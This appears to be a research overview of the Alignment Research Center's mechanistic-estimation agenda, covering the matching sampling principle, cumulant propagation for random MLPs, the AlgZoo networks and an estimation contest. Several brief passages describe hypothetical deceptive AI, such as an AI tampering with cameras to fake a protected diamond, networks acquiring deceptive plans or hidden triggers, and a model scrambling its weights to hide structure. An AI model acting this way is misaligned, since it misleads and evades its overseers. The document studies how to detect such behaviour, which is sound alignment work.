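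This is a reasonable answer to where to draw the line, but it doesn't obviously settle the case of the apples and the Moon, because a search that prefers simple facts might still extend to gravity. Christiano wants to learn roughly the same facts as the model does, and he hasn't yet shown how to limit the search to those facts.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer gives another reason to treat the data and the model differently. Training may have selected weights that fool people, but the facts of nature weren't selected that way unless someone tampered with the data. ARC can therefore count how often people ask for homework help, as long as it doesn't also judge the model by counting.

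In his simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean, and ARC has $T$ samples from it. ARC can use the samples to estimate the mean, and then calculate the average output over the whole curve. For example, let the output be $x^2$, with a true mean and variance of 1, so that the right answer is 2. Averaging the squares of 100 samples gives an expected squared error of

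$$\frac{4\times1^2+2}{100}=0.06.$$

Squaring the average of the samples and adding 1 for the known variance gives an error of about 0.04. Both errors shrink in proportion to $1/T$, but the second method needs only about two thirds as many samples to reach the same error.

The example is easy because someone has already supplied the shape of the distribution. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on problems like this, though within a few months they went from something nobody knew how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions. Christiano says the area has had less attention than the others and isn't ARC's main focus. He thinks ARC could test his ideas fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

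### Tools and other agents

Some of a model's behaviour depends on things outside it. If a model solves problems by writing code and running it in Python, an explanation of its high success rate has to include why the Python interpreter works. If the model searches the web, the explanation has to include something about what is on the web, and if it talks to people, something about human nature. Nobody could find all this in the weights. ARC concluded that the explanation should contain as much information about these things as the model does.

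Matolcsi found this confusing. If the explanation can use only what the model believes, it seems to explain why the model *thinks* it will succeed. ARC agreed that it didn't want this, but he never understood how ARC would get from there to an explanation of why the model actually succeeds.

Christiano replied that the explanation would include facts about the environment, such as "when I type an expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result". ARC would represent these facts flexibly, much as machine learning does, and learn them by trying to predict intermediate quantities. Learning how tools behave would then be part of learning about the world. He thinks that if ARC fails here, it will probably also fail in a well-defined setting such as a Python interpreter, where the environment is known.

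Explanations also tend to appeal to goals. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because its employees are fairly competent and their job is to fill the shelves, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He saw no other concise way to explain a world full of agents, so a formal explanation would need steps like this one. But someone could also explain why the diamond stays on camera by saying that a very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond. This explanation holds whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem comes up if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job.

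Christiano agreed about the last case. If an AI builds another AI, both the developers and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC hopes to give automated researchers the same techniques that it gives human ones, but it does not promise that every future system will be aligned. Christiano's reply does not settle how far an explanation may rely on goals in more ordinary cases, such as the shop. Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

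### The summer of 2025

Matolcsi left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a few months before its work changed. In a 2025 post on ARC's blog, Neyman said ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He credited this mostly to the new goal of outperforming random sampling. ARC had wanted to estimate mathematical quantities before, but it had no standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. The new goal let it compare each method with sampling, by experiment or by proof.

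Winer saw the change happen during the ten weeks he spent at ARC that summer. When he arrived, parts of the plan still didn't make sense to him, and the rest seemed unlikely to work. He thought his awkward questions might eventually cause the organization to collapse, freeing some alignment researchers for more useful work. Then a car hit Christiano, and Hilton took charge while Christiano recovered. Under Hilton, the team wrote down the matching sampling principle. Winer repeatedly proposed counterexamples, which Victor Lecomte refuted.

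By the end of the summer, according to *AI Chased Me From Academia*, several people could explain the agenda to outsiders. Winer still ran into basic questions every few weeks, but often someone other than Christiano could answer them. Some of what Matolcsi could not understand was probably not yet clear to anyone, as Christiano's later remark about 2025 suggests.

The physicist who visited that winter had once tried to follow ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, which made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* calls the new problems "astonishingly concrete". ARC ran much like an academic computer science lab. People had individual projects, met regularly to discuss where they were stuck, and spent much of the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. However, ARC had picked small projects to suit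 the visitor, so the two weeks reveal more about the solvable problems than about the rest.

The new problems were also easy to misunderstand. A researcher who had worked on random networks wrote, in a comment on Neyman's post, that audiences kept confusing two kinds of average. For the tiny "network" $\theta x^2$, where $\theta$ and $x$ are both standard normal, the average output over random weights $\theta$ is 0 for every input. For one particular network, with $\theta=3$, the average over inputs is 3. Physicists know a great deal about the first kind of average, but ARC wants the second. The researcher includes a slide on the difference in every talk, but audience members still recommend a textbook about the first kind by the end.

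Winer also found it hard to do the work part-time. In 2024, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he had written papers about neural networks in a form that academics would recognize. He says they were not received all that well and are no use for alignment. After his summer at ARC, he went back to Princeton with a problem that seemed separate enough to pursue alone, and planned to spend a couple of years flying between the two jobs. After a semester, he missed his colleagues' input, they missed his, and he still didn't understand the full agenda, so in December he decided to join ARC full-time. This is only one person's experience, but it is a reason for caution about his proposal to share out ARC's estimation problems among academics, who would have even less contact with the rest of the work.

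### What remained hard

Winer and the visitor both enjoyed problems in which nobody had arranged the weights or vectors to mean anything. Winer could use methods he knew from physics, such as tensor networks. He describes a cycle in which solving a concrete problem clarified the overall plan and suggested new problems.

Work on structure has frustrated people on both sides of the argument. Winer, who believes in the plan, says ARC still doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. Matolcsi thought this part of the work was so far from its goal that its most likely benefit was a useful technique discovered along the way. He compared this to how interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out what a network's internal values represent.

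ARC was studying networks trained on small algorithmic tasks, partly because such tasks involve no facts about the world. He feared that this avoided the questions that worried him most, but he said that some results could change his mind. If ARC explained a network trained on one such task, he would be impressed but would want to look at the details. If a single method could explain several networks doing different tasks, he would be extremely surprised and would start to hope that it might work on realistic models too.

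## Estimating as well as sampling does (2025–2026)

In 2025 ARC set a test for its estimators. An estimator passes if its errors are no larger than those of a sampler given the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that a passing estimator always exists, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle (MSP). By mid-2026 it had estimators that passed for several problems about random objects, including wide neural networks with random weights, but only partial results for trained networks.

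### The principle

Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$, or a detector's score of that output if there is a detector. Averaging $M_\theta(x)$ over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times its variance. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs and gives an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

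The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* begins with a version of the principle that doesn't quite work. In this version, there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ for every architecture $M$, and advice $\pi$ for every choice of weights $\theta$, with $\pi$ at most a constant times as long as $\theta$. Given the weights, the advice and $\varepsilon$, the estimator should take about as long as the sampler and have no larger a squared error. It should also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

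However, the advice could contain the average output itself. The estimator would then be fast and accurate just by copying it, without using any facts about the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to split the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and to ask for the average over $x$ in a randomly chosen context. The error condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

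The advice may depend on $\theta$ but not on $c$. For example, suppose $M_\theta$ plays out a chess game from position $c$, and $x$ supplies the players' random choices. The average over $x$ is the win rate from that position. There are far more chess positions than weights in any network, so the advice can't list all the win rates and has to contain something that helps with positions in general. The repair depends on having many contexts, because if there were only ten, the advice could still list all ten answers.

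The condition averages over contexts because accuracy in every context would be too strict a requirement. The context $c$ might be a computer program that $M_\theta$ runs on $x$, so an estimator that was accurate for every $c$ would have to predict the behaviour of any program, with no advice about that program.

### Why a match might be possible

The circuit described earlier has 100 input bits and an average output of about 0.49, although a naive heuristic argument gives 0.5. ARC reasons that a gap too large to be chance must come from some structure, such as several gates sharing the same inputs. Given advice that describes this structure, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit.

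Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 possible settings, with no explanation for that figure. The advice contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator uses its allotted time to check the 1,024 cases.

If it has time to check only 512 of them, it can count each of the rest as one half. If the outputs are treated as coin flips, its expected squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for a sampler that makes 512 runs, so its typical error is half as large. ARC expects that for many problems, even the best mechanistic estimate will be only slightly better than sampling over some range of budgets. The principle therefore requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

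ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much structure to exploit. This doesn't follow from the principle, because an estimator could satisfy it without ever beating a sampler. Christiano makes a stronger claim in *Returning to ARC*, where he says ARC believes the "bold conjecture" that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with added computation than the best empirical method.

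### Finding the advice during training

The principle is only that good advice exists, so ARC has a second version, "train and explain", that also covers finding it. A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$. The seed includes the random starting weights and the random choice of examples at each step. ARC conjectures that for every $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into advice $E(s)$, taking at most a constant times as long as $T$. An estimator that receives $T(s)$ as its weights and $E(s)$ as its advice should satisfy the same error condition as before, with both sides averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

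This makes ARC's plan to watch training more precise. If explaining a network took as much computation as training it, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. If $T$ and $E$ both have unlimited time, $T$ can find the worst possible weights and $E$ can find the most helpful advice, which recovers the first version.

The estimator doesn't have to check that the advice is true, so someone has to trust the explainer. Suppose $T$ draws a million sets of random weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average is high by luck, not because of any structure in the weights. An explainer with access to the selection process can report it in the advice, but the estimator has no quick way to confirm the report. ARC could require advice that the estimator can verify, but it would then have to allow the estimator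 more time, by a factor of about the number of weights, which is impractical for a billion-weight model.

### What counts as mechanistic

The principle would be trivial if the estimator did not have to be mechanistic, because sampling itself takes the allowed time and has the allowed expected error. The content of the conjecture therefore depends on what "mechanistic" means, which ARC has not formally defined.

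In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer says the working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what has been observed. The rule applies to every part of a model as well as to the whole. For example, an estimate must not assume that two neurons generally rise and fall together just because they did so on 100 samples.

His example is the earlier question about prime factors. Let $\lambda(i)$, known as the Liouville function, be 1 when the count of prime factors is even and $-1$ when it is odd. The aim is to estimate

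$$S=\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}}\lambda(i).$$

Suppose two people each check the same $m$ numbers. The sampler and the mechanistic estimator report

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\lambda(i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\lambda(i).$$

The two estimates differ only in the number they divide by. In the earlier case, with 60 even results out of 100, the sampler gives 0.2 and the mechanistic estimator gives about 0.00000002. If the values of $\lambda$ behave like coin flips, the true $S$ is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer. But if 60 per cent of all the numbers were even in this sense, the sampler would be right, and the mechanistic estimator would be wrong by 0.2 until someone gave it an argument that accounted for the excess.

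The mechanistic estimator may pick the numbers it checks at random, but it may not treat them as typical. In his post, Eric Neyman suggests a simpler test, that an algorithm is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. He warns that this is not entirely correct, and Winer's example shows one way it fails.

Winer also describes mechanistic estimation as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron is too simple to implement a deceptive plan, but thousands of neurons together could, so the pieces need to be unrelated as well as simple. Many of ARC's algorithms build their final estimate from terms that a well-informed observer would have no reason to think are correlated.

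These descriptions are enough to judge a particular algorithm that plainly never runs the network, but not to prove or refute the principle, since anyone claiming a counterexample would have to say which algorithms it rules out. In the comments on *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a reader raised a related worry that AI systems searching for estimators might find a formula that scores well without explaining anything, such as adding up the constants in a network's last layer. ARC replied that it would probably learn something from any algorithm that was accurate for the computation it used, though this remained to be seen.

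### Cleverer ways to sample

A reader of Neyman's post objected to the word "sampling". The benchmark is simple Monte Carlo, which draws inputs from the given distribution and averages the results. Statisticians have more accurate sampling methods, including importance sampling, and the reader suggested that ARC's estimates could help design better ones.

Neyman answered that these methods do better by exploiting structure in the function, and that a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. He also thinks the mechanistic estimator's ability to match them almost follows from the principle. Suppose an unbiased sampler, however sophisticated, uses random numbers $r$ to estimate the average of $M_\theta$. Its result, $M'_\theta(r)$, can be treated as the output of a new architecture $M'$ with the same average as $M_\theta$. Applying the principle to $M'$ with $\varepsilon=1$ gives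 a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the sampler and has a squared error no larger than the sampler's variance.

He admits that the argument has a gap. The principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, so a sampler with an adjustable number of runs might need a new estimator for every setting. The argument also helps only someone who already believes the principle. According to another comment in the thread, the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not the method samples. ARC's experiments haven't separated the effect of using structure from the effect of avoiding sampling. In its 2024 tests on small transformers, importance sampling beat ARC's own method.

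### Half-spaces and polynomials

The first problem ARC solved under the new test was the random-directions problem it had shown to job applicants. Each of the $k$ random vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ picks out half of $n$-dimensional space, and the estimator has to find the share of directions $x$ that lie in all $k$ half-spaces. This share is also the probability that all $k$ units in a one-layer network with random weights are active at once.

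Let $h_t(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is on the right side of $v_t$ and 0 otherwise. The answer is the average of the product $h_1h_2\cdots h_k$. ARC's algorithm starts with the constant 1 and multiplies in one factor at a time. After each multiplication it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most $d$, so the expression never grows too complicated. At the end it computes the polynomial's exact average.

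Two vectors 60 degrees apart show how this works. If the coordinates of $x$ are independent standard normal variables, the best polynomial of degree 1 for the first factor is

$$h_1(x)\approx\frac12+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(v_1\cdot x).$$

Multiplying this by $h_2$ and averaging gives

$$\frac14+\frac{\cos 60^\circ}{2\pi}\approx0.330.$$

The true share is one third. A polynomial of degree 0, which is just a constant, gives the same one quarter as presuming independence.

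ARC sets $d$ to the largest whole number for which $n^d\le1/\varepsilon^2$. In 100 dimensions, with time for 10,000 samples, $d$ is 2. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has on the order of $n^d$ coefficients, so there is time to handle each coefficient but not to compare every pair. Fitting an ordinary polynomial by regression requires comparing pairs, because terms such as $x_1^2$ and $x_1^4$ are correlated. ARC avoids these comparisons by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, such as $x$, $x^2-1$ and $x^3-3x$, which are uncorrelated when $x$ is standard normal.

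### Products of random factors

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to other functions of the form

$$M(c,x)=F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x),$$

where $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are random and $F$ is simple. These problems have no trained weights, so the estimator needs no advice.

One example is counting the solutions of a random logical formula. Each $c_i$ is a clause such as "$x_1$ or not $x_4$ or $x_7$", and $F$ is 1 if the true-or-false assignment $x$ satisfies every clause. Each clause is true for seven eighths of all assignments. If clauses were independent, 20 of them would all be true for $(7/8)^{20}$, or about 7 per cent, of assignments. Clauses that share variables change this figure, and the estimator must calculate by how much. Exact counting is believed to take far too long in the worst case, but ARC needs only an estimate that does as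 well as sampling on average over random formulas.

Another is the permanent of a random table, where $x$ is a choice of entries and the factors are the chosen entries. The permanent is the average product times the number of possible choices.

As with half-spaces, the estimator alternates between two steps. It multiplies in the next factor, which ARC calls deduction, and then simplifies the result, which ARC calls projection. The difficulty is deciding what to discard. Let $g$ be the product of the factors so far and $f$ the product of those still to come. The final answer is the average of $fg$, so a feature of $g$ matters only to the extent that $f$ is likely to overlap with it. The estimator hasn't processed $f$ yet, but it can use the distribution from which the remaining factors come. This determines a table of averages,

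$$\mathcal K(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_f[f(x)f(y)].$$

The eigenfunctions of $\mathcal K$ are independent patterns that $f$ might contain, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly $f$ tends to contain that pattern. The estimator keeps the parts of $g$ that match the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue it leaves out bounds the squared error.

Finding the eigenfunctions requires a lot of symmetry, which these problems have but trained networks generally lack. ARC reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and for random formulas. They do worse relative to sampling on the permanents of tables filled with 0s and 1s. Tables of 1s and −1s are easy because the products being added are uncorrelated, as the values of $\lambda$ are presumed to be. Winer found another method that also works for formulas. It works even if an adversary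 chooses the sizes of certain coefficients, as long as their signs are random, so it covers slightly more than purely random problems.

ARC published these results as internal notes and was not sure when it would write them up as a paper.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's most developed result is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, six researchers consider networks with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each,

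$$M_\theta(x)=W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big),$$

where each $W$ is an $n\times n$ table of random weights and $\phi$ is usually ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. The inputs are standard normal. Given one particular set of weights, the algorithm estimates the average of each output without running any input through the network.

It is a form of cumulant propagation, with a setting $K$ for the highest order of cumulant to track. With $K=2$ it tracks means and covariances:

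1. Start with the inputs, which all have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance with each other.
2. To pass through a table of weights $W$, replace the list of means $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and the table of covariances $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. To pass through the ReLU, treat each value as normally distributed and calculate its new mean and variance exactly. Multiply the covariance of each pair of units by the probability that the first is positive and the probability that the second is.
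4. Repeat for every layer, and return the means at the end.

For example, suppose two units have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. After the ReLU, each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Each is positive half the time, so the estimated covariance is $0.1\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.025$. The true covariance is about 0.0258.

The shortcut for covariances would be inaccurate for variances. A variance is a unit's covariance with itself, but the shortcut would turn a variance of 1 into 0.25 instead of the correct 0.34. In a wide network, the covariance between two different units is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so the shortcut's error shrinks as the network grows, but variances don't shrink, and the error in them wouldn't either. The algorithm therefore gives special treatment to every cumulant in which the same unit appears more than once. When the researchers removed this treatment and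 a related correction, the squared error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

With $K=1$, the algorithm tracks only the means and the average variance. With $K=3$ or more, it replaces $\phi$ with a sum of Hermite polynomials and computes how the higher cumulants combine.

Other researchers had derived formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU by 1999, and later extended them to covariances. The new work covers cumulants of any order and analyses the size of the errors. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the goal of beating sampling led the team to the details that made the 2022 method accurate enough.

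### What ARC proved and what it measured

The theorems hold for any fixed number of layers as the width $n$ goes to infinity, on average over the random weights. They assume that $\phi$ is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, though the researchers believe they could extend the proofs. Reaching a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ takes a sampler time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The basic algorithm matches this. A version that stores the higher cumulants in a more compact form needs only

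$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

which is faster by a factor of $n$. This stronger result requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be no more than about $1/n^2$, and both results require it to shrink no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

For example, with $K=2$ and width $n=256$, multiplying the covariance table by the weights takes about as much computation as 256 runs of the network. The squared error is of order $1/n^2$, and sampling would need about $256^2=65{,}536$ runs to match it. Both figures leave out constants, and those in the error grow with depth.

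The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide with between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The researchers found the true averages with about 17 billion samples and measured computation in arithmetic operations. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on simple sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

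Depth is the main weakness. The researchers conjecture that the squared error is at most about

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K},$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error by 4 when $K=2$ and by 16 when $K=4$, whereas a sampler's error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for random networks that are very deep, or for networks of a fixed width as the required accuracy increases.

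Operation counts also make the method look somewhat better than it is in practice. The researchers excluded from the counts repeated calculations that their program performs but a better one could skip. Measured by running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, though ARC says it made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. With a computing budget of about 5,695 samples, sampling gives poor estimates of probabilities far below one in 5,695. The algorithm with $K=3$ had a relative error under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and was more accurate than every other method they compared until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. But the values in a wide random network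 are close to normally distributed, so a few cumulants describe even the tails well. The networks also had no deliberately hidden triggers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect one.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can work on them directly. The researchers used this to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This succeeded but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

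### From random weights to trained ones

Networks with random weights haven't been trained, and ARC most needs to handle training because that is how a network acquires its skills and would acquire any deceptive plan. ARC compares its position to a proof by induction, in which networks with random weights are the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the advice each time training adjusts the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder, since a trained network may depend on a few particular high-order cumulants, and the advice would have to identify which ones.

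ARC has considered reducing the inductive step to the base case. If the advice were a description of the weights, compressed until no structure remained, that description might look random, and a method for random weights could handle it. ARC doesn't think the idea quite works as first stated, because a model could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is infeasible to reverse, and the structure that mattered might then be in the scrambled version.

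Other types of random network may be a harder test. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, and with enough steps it can carry out any computation. Neyman's post suggests that interesting structure is much more likely to arise by chance in such networks, and that a solution for random recurrent networks could therefore be major progress towards the full principle. One researcher behind the MLP result was less keen, because wide recurrent networks with random weights still have normally distributed values, in a sense that trained deep networks do not. The researcher wanted to reach networks without that property as soon as possible.

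### Training only the second layer

By late 2025 ARC had begun work on trained networks. It took an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, left the first layer of weights random, and trained the second with gradient descent. The estimator has to match sampling on average over the random first layer, even for the worst possible second layer.

Cumulant propagation isn't suited to this, because the low-order cumulants may no longer be the most important. Suppose training has made the network compute $x^2-1$ from a single input $x$, just before a final ReLU. The first four cumulants of $x^2-1$ are 0, 2, 8 and 48, so they grow with order. An estimator that kept only the mean and variance would put the average output at 0.56, but the true figure is 0.48.

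ARC instead approximates the whole function from the inputs to the final ReLU as a high-degree polynomial, written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. In the example, one coefficient is enough, because $x^2-1$ is itself a Hermite polynomial. In general, the coefficients fill one table for each degree, and the advice contains these tables. The necessary tables fit in the advice as long as the hidden layer has more units than the sampler has runs. ARC believes an explainer could learn the tables alongside gradient descent.

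The estimator can then write each cumulant of the function as an infinite sum, in which every term multiplies copies of the tables together in a different pattern. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to add up enough terms by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for ways to skip terms that must be negligible. Similar sums appear in the algorithm for random MLPs. In replies to comments on *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC said it had been studying these sums in their own right, partly because harder networks seem to require them.

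Neyman wasn't sure a complete algorithm would beat sampling in practice. It would probably be complicated, which might make it slow, but an algorithm that matched sampling on the worst second layer could do better on a typical one.

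## Trained networks and a public contest (2026)

ARC's best results are for untrained networks. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a set of trained networks small enough for a person to read every weight, to test whether a method can handle learned structure. ARC could explain few of these networks and invited other researchers to try. In May it opened a contest to improve on its estimates for networks with random weights. These networks have millions of weights but no learned structure, so the contest tests only how accurate a method is for the amount of computation it uses.

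### What AlgZoo contains

The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC trained them on four types of algorithmic task. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update a few stored values after each number. ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list 4, 9, 7, that is the third position.

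ARC mainly judges an explanation of such a network by whether it gives a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy that matches sampling. A method might get one network right by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights to make many variants and averages the errors over them. Surprise accounting sets a harder test, under which ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into choosing its weights. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, would count as 10 bits.

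| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

### A ten-parameter network, step by step

With only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, the second largest is simply the smaller. The network keeps two stored values. ARC built a version by hand that is always right. After reading $x_0$, it stores $\max(0,x_0)$ and $\max(0,-x_0)$. After reading $x_1$, it replaces them with

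$$u=\max(0,\,x_1-x_0),\qquad v=\max(0,\,x_0-x_1).$$

It then gives the first position a score of $u-v$ and the second a score of $v-u$, and picks the higher. If the inputs are 3 and 5, it stores 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so it correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has less tidy weights and gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC explains its accuracy as follows:

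1. Rescale the stored values so that the weights on the input are exactly 1 and −1. This leaves the output unchanged.
2. Let $\Delta$ be the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive when $x_0>x_1$. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, $\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1$ for some positive $a_0$ and $a_1$.
3. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line $x_0=x_1$. Checking which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger is enough to show that $\Delta$ has the right sign throughout each of them.
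4. The other two wedges contain the line. The network is reliable there only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are almost equal, and they agree to about one part in $2^{11}$.
5. Mistakes therefore occur only in two thin slivers next to the line, which make up about $1/(2\pi\times2^{11})$, or one in 13,000, of all directions. The measured error rate is very close to this.

The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. ARC counts 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in step 3, and 22 for the two near-equalities in step 4. ARC finds it plausible that training needed about 40 bits of optimization, since training probably had to balance those coefficients.

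### Where understanding stops

This explanation requires checking every wedge, and the number of regions to check grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid repeating similar checks. ARC's estimates roughly match those from sampling, but it is less sure that it fully understands this network.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC found two stored values that together track the largest number so far. One holds the previous maximum, and the other holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. As the network reads 3, 1 and 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2), and the two values add up to the maximum each time. Other stored values depend on the maximum of the list with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and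 the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

ARC extended the idea to build by hand a network that is 99 per cent accurate. But this network has 22 stored values while the trained one has 16, and ARC could not match most of those 16 to its own. Most of the 11 values ARC had not analysed depend on many others, and ARC did not account for the errors in its approximations. It therefore knows what some parts of the trained network do but can't calculate from this how often the whole network is right. ARC would regard matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major research breakthrough. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so a full explanation of one would presumably have to cover whatever makes these small networks difficult to explain.

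At least two readers of ARC's post have since worked on the 432-parameter network. One closely fitted four of its stored values with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that after a large input, it becomes fairly predictable which units are active, so many steps reduce to a single linear calculation. Neither reader's posts include a mechanistic estimate of accuracy that matches sampling. *candle-mi 0.1.8*, an interpretability software library developed outside ARC, supports the AlgZoo networks.

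### The contest

ARC runs the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each unit in the last layer when the inputs are standard normal. They may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

Some contestants asked for trained networks instead. ARC replied that people could then spend a lot of computation beforehand fitting a formula that predicts the average output from the weights, and that this formula would be hard to beat with mechanistic methods.

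AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give these settings:

| Round | Units per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8\times10^{10}$ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.72\times10^{11}$ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2\times10^{12}$ |

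In every round the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. For Phase 1, the score on each network was

$$\text{mean squared error}\times\max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{computation used}}{\text{budget}}\right),$$

and lower is better. A plain sampler gets about the same score whether it makes 10,000 runs or 60,000, because doubling the runs halves the error and doubles the multiplier. To improve its score, it has to get more accuracy from each operation.

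Phase 1 had prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the best scores, and Phase 2 doubles each amount. A separate prize, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, goes to the method that most improves ARC's understanding. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that ARC is most interested in mechanistic ideas, and less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. A contestant could therefore win the largest prize with a method that does little for ARC's research.

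### Sampling leads in Phase 1

In the warm-up round, the best entries appeared to combine ARC's third-order cumulant propagation with small learned networks. The contest's networks had four times as many layers in Phase 1, and AIcrowd reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

Most of what is known about those methods comes from participants. The fullest account is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* by jamesrahenry (2026), a contestant who summarized the published write-ups with the help of a language model. The census uses scores from the public leaderboard, but AIcrowd decides prizes on fresh networks, so a program tuned to the public ones may drop in the ranking. Most high-scoring contestants published nothing.

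The number of contestants is uncertain. The census matched 147 leaderboard rows before and after the final rescore, which suggests well over a hundred teams. An earlier version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions, but each team could submit up to 50 a day, so that figure doesn't show how many teams took part.

| Method | Public score in Phase 1 | Improvement on plain sampling |
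|---|---:|---:|
| Plain sampling | $6.5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | 0.4 |
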